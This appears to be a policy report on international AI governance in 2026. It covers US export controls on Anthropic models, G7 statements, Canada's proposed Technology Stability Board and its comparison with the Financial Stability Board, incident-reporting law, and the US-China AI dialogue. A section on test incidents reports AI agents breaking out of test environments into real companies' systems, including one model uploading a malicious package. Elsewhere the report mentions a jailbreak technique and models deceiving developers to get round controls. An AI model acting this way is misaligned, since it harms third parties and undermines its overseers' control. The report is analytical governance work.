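The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, but only a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

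Anthropic had made one technical change, training a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending systems.

The company also published four commitments to the US government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
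- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this was already happening, and Anthropic did not present the commitments as formal conditions for lifting the ban. Lutnick said in a public post that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No US law requires such approval. The commitments give the other six G7 governments no right to test a model or be told about a jailbreak.

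Anthropic's other proposal, a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, could be more useful to them. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first. With an agreed scale, a government could at least explain to its allies why it had acted, and they could check its reasoning. But companies are writing the first draft, and governments would have to accept its thresholds before the scale could settle a dispute like the one in June.

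### What became of the trusted partners scheme

In Évian the leaders discussed the "trusted partners" scheme as a way for allies to strengthen their cyber defences despite the American restrictions. Macron expected progress on access within weeks. The leaders left the scheme out of their statement, and there is no public record of any members, conditions or starting date.

On 26 June the American government used the phrase "trusted partners" more narrowly, for organisations it had approved to use Mythos 5. The ones Anthropic announced were all American. Another American developer released new models that day to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. The developer called this a short-term step. A form of the idea therefore survived, but the American government chose the partners and the G7 had no role.

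The return of Fable 5 removed the most urgent reason for a G7 scheme, because ordinary customers abroad could use the model again. Access to Mythos remained unresolved. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. When it later released Mythos 5.1, access was again limited to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

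A real scheme would have had to grant access either to whole countries or to individual organisations. Approving whole countries is risky, since even a trusted government has careless companies and foreign spies on its territory. Vetting individual organisations is safer but slow, and it leaves the American government deciding which French bank deserves protection. The allies could have asked for a say in the criteria, or for a promise of notice before a suspension. Either would have been a smaller request than a share in the decision, and would have addressed much of Macron's complaint about reliability.

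### Why the allies had so little influence

The American government could act alone because Anthropic is an American company under American law. Lutnick imposed, narrowed and lifted the ban in three letters. The government could also veto any G7 text criticising the order. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but could not simply side with its foreign customers.

The allies' dependence on American AI models further weakened their position. Between 70% and 80% of Europeans use these models, according to The National (2026). Buying from a second American company, as Osborne had proposed in May, protects a bank against one company's decision but not against an order from the US government. In July the European Commission, partly to reduce this dependence, invited bids to build up to seven large AI computing centres with €10 billion of public money, which it had been planning since before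 the ban. The centres will take years to build and will not by themselves produce a model as good as Mythos.

The allies also had no easy way to separate the defensive uses they wanted from the attacks the Americans feared. Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the ban as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders do this every day, and an attacker would start the same way. A rule against the dangerous behaviour would therefore block much of the useful behaviour too, as the new classifier showed on a small scale. Governments can limit access to people they trust, but any dispute about the technology would then be about who is trustworthy.

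The US government moved much faster than the G7, which made all of this worse. The Commerce Department issued its order three days after the models came out and withdrew it 18 days later. The G7 finance chiefs discussed a framework in April and gave work to their experts in May, and their leaders asked for more discussion in June. On 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned, Katayama said that the G7 would discuss standards for AI security and defence, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). She explained that banks needed to decide which systems to repair first if advanced models found many flaws at once. American banks with early access had been facing that problem since the spring.

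## Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board

The G7 gave more work to its existing expert groups, but Canada wanted a new institution. In mid-September 2026 its prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested an international body for AI safety modelled on the G20's Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board". The board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Four days earlier, Solomon had convened G20 ministers to talk about AI safety.

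### What is known about the board

The reports of these remarks do not specify the board's members, legal powers or budget, whether developers would have to submit their models, or what would happen to a model that failed testing. Solomon said that safe AI "will require global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation", and that Canada was working with its partners "to see where this lands". He was describing an idea under discussion, at a time when OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and AI executives' calls for a slowdown had alarmed the public.

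The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, came closest to supporting the proposal, saying Europe would work with countries including Canada on evaluating models, early warnings and AI security. That covers much of what the board would do, but she did not endorse the board itself. President Trump repeated his opposition to regulation in a speech at the UN on the day Solomon spoke. He had earlier claimed that the calls for regulation were the product of a conspiracy. Canada had also recently pulled out of trade talks with the United States, which probably made US support less likely.

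As of 22 September, the board had not been launched or formally announced, and it appears not to have been launched by early December. The G7's digital ministers considered a high-level expert group in October, and Canada signed the Paris call in November. The call's common framework for evaluating models would do part of the board's job without a new institution.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

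In the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the collapse of a few large institutions quickly damaged economies around the world. In response, the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group that the G7 had founded ten years earlier, and China was among the new members. This is encouraging for Canada because it shows that a group started by the G7 can later admit China.

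The FSB brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions and specialist groups of regulators (FSB, 2026). The Bank for International Settlements hosts its secretariat in Basel. Six regional groups connect it with about 70 other jurisdictions.

Its standards take effect in three steps:

1. The members agree on a recommendation by consensus. Specialist bodies write some of the standards, including the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold.
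2. Each government puts the recommendation into its own law or regulations. Nothing the FSB decides is legally binding.
3. The FSB and the specialist bodies check what each government has done, and report to the G20.

Much of the checking is peer review, in which members examine either one country or one subject across many countries. Members are obliged to take part, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. The results can embarrass them. In October 2026, a review found that few members had arranged public funding in advance that could credibly support a large failing bank, the FSB's *Press Releases* show.

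The FSB also publishes a list of banks whose failure would disrupt the wider financial system because of their size, complexity and connections. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, designed the method for selecting them. The list has contained 29 or 30 banks every year since 2011, including Chinese ones. The standards call for these banks to be able to absorb larger losses than others and to have plans for their own collapse, and for supervisors to watch them more closely. The FSB first published a similar list for insurers in 2013, suspended it in 2020 and dropped it two years later in favour of a broader assessment of the industry.

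### Do governments follow its recommendations?

FSB members mostly adopt the financial reforms they agree to, but often late. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), led by former FSB chair Randal Quarles, found that members had adopted most of the 2010 Basel III requirements, in many cases well after the deadline. Reforms of the derivatives market were largely complete. Members were supposed to apply the second part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, from January 2023, but by September 2025 neither Britain nor the United States had fully done so. Britain planned to start in 2027. A 2023 American proposal had failed to win public acceptance, and the government had set no new date. The EU had finished its rules on market risk but delayed applying them.

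Quarles estimated that Basel III would take nearly 20 years to be fully applied. Even so, the review credited the parts already in force with helping to prevent a worse banking crisis in 2023.

The recommendations that governments agreed soon after the 2008 financial crisis have the best record. Quarles suggested that the memory of the crisis may have motivated governments, and that the pandemic later distracted regulators. If the first explanation is right, a board for AI would start at a disadvantage, because AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale.

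The final review, in October 2026, attributed slow progress mainly to differences in national laws, markets and capacity, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026). It also found that the FSB had not always taken these differences into account, which made some recommendations needlessly hard to apply. For new risks, it advised the FSB to start with high-level principles and add detailed requirements only as it came to understand the risk better. This approach is sensible for banking, but frontier AI has had general principles since the Hiroshima code of 2023 and still lacks detailed requirements.

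### The FSB chair's letters of 2026

Two weeks before Carney made his proposal, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, the current FSB chair, gave a good argument for it in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He wrote on 31 August, while they were meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber attacks and undermine confidence across the financial system, partly because so many firms depend on the same few technology suppliers. According to *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026), he added that many countries had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models.

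Bailey asked governments to treat the safe release and deployment of advanced models as a priority, and to act "on a global basis". He also said financial firms should get better at finding and fixing flaws, and be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal" (empty machines) after a serious attack. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) also lists the risk that a fall in the value of one AI company or large cloud provider could spread to the rest, because they have invested heavily in each other.

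The requests to banks are much more specific than the request to governments. The FSB's members supervise banks and can tell them to practise recovering from an attack, but they have no such authority over Anthropic or Moonshot. The FSB said it was looking at what it could do within its mandate and expertise, which don't cover testing AI models for biological risks or loss of control.

Bailey next wrote to the same officials on 12 October, before their meeting in Bangkok. The letter came with a note on stablecoins (digital currencies meant to hold a steady value) and a finished set of 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. Four of the practices deal with company-wide governance and the other eight with managing risks, including cyber attacks and dependence on suppliers.

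In the final text, the FSB asks for closer human supervision of riskier uses and clear thresholds at which an AI agent must get a person's approval. An earlier draft advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed that advice and warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

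These practices are useful to a bank deciding whether to let an agent make payments. They are not binding and are not meant as a new international standard. They do little to answer the request in the August letter, because they cover how banks use a model after its release but not the developer's decision to release it.

### What would carry over to AI

The FSB leaves bank examinations to national supervisors and compares their rules and results. Solomon's board, by contrast, would evaluate AI models itself. Canada has therefore described two institutions: a small secretariat that coordinates national regulators, and a laboratory with its own testers, computers and access to unreleased models. The laboratory would cost far more, and developers would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets.

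Under the coordinating version, most members would have nobody to carry out the board's recommendations, such as a test before release. A bank supervisor can demand records, order a bank to raise capital and, in the worst case, take away its licence. Most countries have no authority with similar powers over AI models. The EU is a partial exception, because its AI law gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise but no power to stop a release. The US government stopped one in June, using an export law that fitted the case badly.

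Canada could reply that international standards sometimes come first and give governments a reason to create the authority. The FSB asked its members to give authorities new legal powers to wind up failing banks, and many did, though gaps remain. But those countries already had bank supervisors and had just spent large sums of public money rescuing banks.

A list of important developers would carry over more easily. Fewer than 30 companies build models near the frontier, so governments could place stricter requirements on them and spare small firms. The criteria would have to change, since a small company can release a dangerous model. An annual list would also be updated too slowly, because Chinese developers trail American ones by only months.

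Peer review could work too, and it would not require any company to hand over a model. Members could examine whether Britain, Japan or Canada has qualified testers, a legal way to get access to unreleased models and a plan for responding to a bad test result. The network of government institutes already compares test methods, but it does not judge whether its members' governments are prepared. A board could do that without duplicating the institutes' work.

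The best reason to copy the Financial Stability Board (FSB) is that China and the United States both belong to it and take part in reviews of their financial rules. The FSB works by consensus, so on a board modelled on it, either country could block a recommendation on AI, as the United States blocked a joint G7 statement in October. Canada could start the board without the United States, but the board would then have few frontier developers to evaluate unless companies joined on their own, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did with the Paris call.

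Delay also does more harm in AI than in banking. If a government adopts a capital rule five years late, its banks are weaker in the meantime, but they can still raise the capital afterwards. A rule adopted after a dangerous open-weight model has been released cannot undo the release.

### Rival designs

Other proposals draw on how governments oversee stockbrokers, aircraft and nuclear material. They differ most in who examines the developers and what happens to those who refuse.

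| Design | Who examines | What gives it force | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Stability Board | The board, according to Solomon | Nothing announced | Not announced; China belongs to the FSB |
| Industry standards body | Experts funded by developers, with US backing | Possibly access to the US market | No role, but its models would face the same tests |
| Civil aviation | National agencies, which an international body audits | Other states can refuse entry to unsafe airlines | Member of the aviation body |
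| Nuclear inspection | International inspectors | Treaty duties, with breaches reported to the Security Council | Member, but accepts inspections only voluntarily |

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published the industry version of such a board on 14 July 2026. It is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American brokers under government oversight. Developers would pay for the new body, but independent experts would hold a majority on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological risks and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among leading developers if the danger became serious enough, according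 to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

This plan is much more detailed than Canada's, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed it. Its weakness is that the US government would still control access. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* also pointed out that Hassabis had not explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Market access partly answers this, because a company that wants American customers would have a reason to submit its models. That incentive would matter less to a developer that gives its weights away and earns money elsewhere.

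Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a public agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would be the national supervisor that a stability board needs, but only in one country. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, links the national agencies. It sets standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but it does not certify aircraft.

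*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) built on this by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. The obvious objection is that officials can inspect or refuse an aircraft when it lands, while anyone can copy a file of model weights across a border unseen. The import ban is a reasonable reply for manufacturers, which have to sell their goods openly, but it would not stop a criminal group. It would also be expensive to use against China, because many American companies already run Chinese models.

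Nuclear inspection is the most demanding of these designs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit sites to check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Critics of the comparison say that uranium is scarce and measurable, while software is easy to copy and hard to find. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) answers that training advanced AI takes thousands of highly specialised chips, which are physical objects. Baker concluded that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking past nuclear ones, provided governments first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. This reply is convincing for large training runs, but not for model weights that are already public.

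The politics of the nuclear system are a worse fit for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections, but the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agreement on the same terms would exempt the two countries that build the most capable models from full inspections. If an agreement did cover them, reporting a breach to the Security Council would achieve little, because either country could veto a response.

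Canada's proposal is less demanding than either of these. A stability board would need no treaty, and governments could begin with peer review while they decided whether to give anyone the power to block a release. The aviation model suggests that they should first set up a competent authority in each country where developers work.

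## The G7 digital ministers' statement of October 2026

While Canada argued for a new institution, France tried to connect the G7's existing groups. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, met her G7 counterparts online on 20 October 2026, and France then published a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. 春夏冬, whose account follows the Japanese government's translation of the statement, reports that Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the meeting's other subject, protecting children online.

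### What the statement covers

The statement divides the risks into two groups. Some come from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Others come from people who might use a model for cyber attacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

The ministers discussed what developers could do to find, assess and reduce these risks at every stage, including before a model reaches the market. The inclusion of pre-market measures is the statement's most useful point, because measures taken after an open-weight release come too late. But the ministers spoke only of "appropriate" measures that developers "could" take, which would cover a company's own checklist as well as a government test.

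The statement is firmer on sharing information. It says G7 members need to coordinate and more closely align how they identify risks and incidents and inform each other about them. Jiji Press reported that the ministers also agreed to consider common methods for assessing risk. This goes only slightly further than the G7 declaration in May. According to its Japanese text, all seven governments supported more work on making their risk assessment frameworks comparable.

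The statement's new element was a high-level group, which the ministers listed as one option for better coordination. The group would connect the G7's separate tracks, especially when a serious situation involving a frontier model was developing quickly. The option did not include the model testing France had wanted.

Even the smaller version did not win American support. Le Hénanff said the United States preferred its own approach and wanted to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). An anonymous White House official called the French plan vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together government and industry ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The complaint about vagueness is fair,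 since the public accounts leave open who would sit in the group and who could call a meeting, but negotiators could have settled those details quickly if both sides had wanted the group.

France planned to reopen the talks in December, the last month of its presidency. Until then, Le Hénanff intended to pursue the idea in Europe with help from INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation.

### The four channels

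A footnote to the statement lists the existing G7 groups that already deal with some part of the problem:

- **The Digital and Technology Working Group** belongs to the digital ministers' track, which produced the May declaration and the October statement.
- **The Cybersecurity Working Group** consists of national cybersecurity agencies. In May 2026 it published a list of the minimum information that a record of an AI system's components should contain, so that users can quickly identify weak parts. Germany and Italy led the negotiations, according to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026).
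- **The Cyber Expert Group** brings together cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. It had urged governments to monitor AI's cyber risks in October 2025, six months before Mythos, in a statement that HM Treasury (2025) published.
- **The Ise-Shima Cyber Group** belongs to the foreign ministers' track. The G7 created it at its 2016 summit in Japan, and it deals with how states should behave in cyberspace.

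If a new model found a flaw in software that thousands of banks use, cybersecurity agencies would know how to limit the damage, and financial supervisors would know which banks needed to keep the software running. Digital ministries would probably have the best contacts at the model's developer. If the developer were Chinese, diplomats would have to approach Beijing. None of these groups is responsible for contacting the others.

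The four channels suit a cyber emergency much better than a biological one. Three of them specialise in cybersecurity, and none represents health ministries. The G7's partnership against weapons of mass destruction, founded in 2002, is not on the list. None of the four channels is clearly suited to handling loss of control either. A high-level group built only from these channels would therefore lack expertise on some of the dangers the ministers named.

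### What members' own laws require

The ministers said that their countries' approaches were converging. Their rules are converging in the subjects they cover, such as testing and incident reporting, but much less in their legal force.

| Jurisdiction | Testing before release | Reporting incidents | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (including France, Germany and Italy) | Compulsory for the most capable models | Compulsory | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
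| US federal government | Voluntary | No general duty under AI law | No general power; it used export law in June |
| California | Large developers must publish their methods and results | Compulsory, but for a narrow range of incidents | None |
| Japan | Voluntary | No specific duty | None |
| Canada | Voluntary | No specific duty | None |
| UK | Voluntary | No specific duty | None |

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

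A code of practice from July 2025 turns these duties into procedures. Signatories promise to send the Commission a report on a model's risks, normally by the time the model reaches the EU market. The code sets deadlines for a first report on an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing is optional, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

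California has gone further than Trump's June order on voluntary testing. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

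Japan's AI law of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate problems and give advice. It contains no fines, though that may change. Two days after the G7 meeting, the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked ministers to review the law and strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute, according to *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (Japanese prime minister's office, 2026). He set an end-of-year deadline for plans to spread AI through the economy, but stronger governance could wait until after New Year.

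Canada's last attempt at a general AI law lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Britain has no law specifically for frontier developers either. Canada's AI Safety Institute and Britain's AISI both need developers' consent to test unreleased models, though AISI's expertise gives companies a reason to cooperate.

### What a working group could agree on

A G7 group could do a lot under these laws, mainly by organising information governments already have, but it could not give those governments powers over developers that they lack under domestic law.

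1. **A scale for incidents.** Members could agree on what counts as serious and use the same categories when they warn each other. They could not change the definitions in the AI Act or California's law, so companies would still have to apply several definitions to one event.
2. **Named contacts.** Each government could choose one office to receive urgent warnings at any hour. This would cost little and needs no legislation.
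3. **Sharing what companies report.** Governments could pass on information that developers gave them voluntarily, if the developers agreed. Compulsory reports are harder. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential material with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement, which the G7 could prepare. California's law allows state officials to pass reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign ones.
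4. **Comparable tests.** National institutes could run the same tests and explain differences in the results, as their international network already does. A developer outside the EU's rules could still refuse to provide an unreleased model.
5. **Notice of government decisions.** The United States could promise to warn allies before it cut off their access to a model. Such a promise would have helped in June, and would leave the American government free to act.
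6. **A hold on release.** Members could agree on when they would ask a developer to wait. Making the developer wait would require new law in Britain, Canada and Japan, and a clearer legal basis than export controls in the United States.

The second and fifth items are the best place to start, because they depend only on governments' own conduct and would give the Americans little reason to complain about bureaucracy. The third would be more valuable in an emergency, but lawyers would need time to prepare it, so members would have to settle it beforehand.

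None of these items would bind Chinese developers. The October statement describes the G7 as a place for "like-minded" countries to coordinate, so China's absence is deliberate. G7 governments could still agree to jointly test a Chinese open-weight model on the day of its release and share the results.

### Who had to report the test incidents?

In the summer of 2026, models from at least four American developers entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings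 were real. CNN reported a similar break-in by a Meta model in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

The Hugging Face case shows why other governments need to hear about such events. Developers around the world download models from its library, so an intruder who tampered with the files could reach users in every G7 country. The rules on who must tell whom are nevertheless full of gaps:

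| Who would tell whom | Present rules | Under the October proposal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Hugging Face | No duty under the AI laws above | No change |
| OpenAI to the US government | No duty under the June order, which concerns testing before release | Voluntary reporting, perhaps in a common format |
| OpenAI to California | Only if the event met the state's narrow definition | No change |
| OpenAI to the European Commission | Within five days for a serious breach, if the model was covered | No change |
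| Hugging Face to data protection authorities | In the EU, normally within 72 hours if the breach put personal data at risk | No change |
| The US government to other G7 members | No duty | An expectation of sharing, but no legal duty |

California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in that harmed nobody would probably fall outside the definition, even if the method was alarming.

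The EU's rules fit the case better, but they may not cover an unreleased model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The five-day deadline probably applied if OpenAI's agents ran on a model that Europeans could already use, but OpenAI could argue that it did not apply if they ran on an experimental one. Companies may therefore find it easiest to keep an escape from a test quiet when the model is newest and least understood.

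Hugging Face's own duties would depend mainly on what the intruder accessed. A data protection authority needs to know whose information leaked, and may have no reason to ask how an AI agent escaped its test environment. Anthropic's promise to tell the US government about jailbreaks and misuse leaves a similar gap, because a model escaping during the company's own test is neither.

The French proposal would mainly have helped at the end of this chain. If the American government had learned of the break-in and chosen to tell other governments, a high-level group could have passed the warning to cybersecurity agencies, which could check for tampered files, and to financial supervisors, who could ask banks what they had downloaded. But the United States had just declined to join the group. Because most of the developers are American, it would often be the first government to know, and the others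 would depend on it to tell them.

The Paris call of November covers more of the problem because developers signed it too. The signatories saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. Developers also promised to have ways to shut models down during training and internal use. However, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call was too weak, and that criticism is justified on incident reporting.

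Even so, by 10 November Japan and the UK had joined Canada and France in signing the call, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Those four G7 governments could begin using common incident categories without waiting for the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also signed, so they could test the system on the July break-in.

### Britain and Canada's smaller alternative

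A week before the G7 meeting, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security first announced in May 2024. Under the new version, set out in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Britain had agreed closer ties with Australia on AI risks in May, as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced.

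The partnership avoids the G7's main difficulty because two willing governments can act without the consent of the other five. It also builds on existing institutes, so officials can start work without deciding who should chair a new body. Both governments would learn more from evaluating one model together than from issuing another statement on why such work is valuable.

Its reach is limited by the same facts that weaken the G7. Neither country has a developer at the frontier, and neither can compel a foreign company to hand over an unreleased model. If AISI learns something under a confidentiality agreement with a developer, it may need permission before telling its Canadian counterpart. The public statement sets no deadline for reporting an incident.

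The two governments plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They could then exchange warnings with Washington without a joint G7 statement. France, Germany, Italy and Japan are outside the Five Eyes, so they would still depend on someone deciding to warn them.

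## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to keep talking about the technology's risks and benefits. The following month, the United States refused to join a G7 group on frontier AI. By early December, neither the United States nor China appears to have announced that the channel was working.

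### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese government saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of security risks.

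Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in May 2026, this was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how they were staffed. The two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue, which Xiao (2026) calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

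Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks, but only the Chinese government announced this as a formal result of the summit. Its Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had published a fact sheet two days earlier, with a headline about "historic deals" for workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

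The American position on AI came mostly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This subject is awkward for China because its developers let anyone download their best models.

Bessent thought the meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In July the Chinese government was still deciding which ministries to send, and it wanted technical rather than political discussions, according to Quartz (2026). Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reported that, shortly before the talks, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries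 signed principles on emerging technologies.

The first official round of the dialogue took place in New York in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The discussion was part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

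Economic officials have taken over work that diplomats and security officials led in 2024. This helps because both presidents follow the trade talks closely and the teams meet often. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too, and the officials discussing safety also bargain over chips and market access.

### What the two governments wrote down in September

Both governments published results after the Washington summit of 23–25 September, and this time both included AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages.

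| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
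| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts match on everything important. The oddest difference is what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese list of results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the channel should cover today's models, but an outsider could easily take the term to mean only future systems far more capable than people.

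Neither text defines an incident, names an office to receive warnings or sets a deadline for sending them. They also do not limit what developers may build. Trump made that explicit on 26 September, when he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, and perhaps two, compared with Epoch AI's average of seven months.

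### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese account has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

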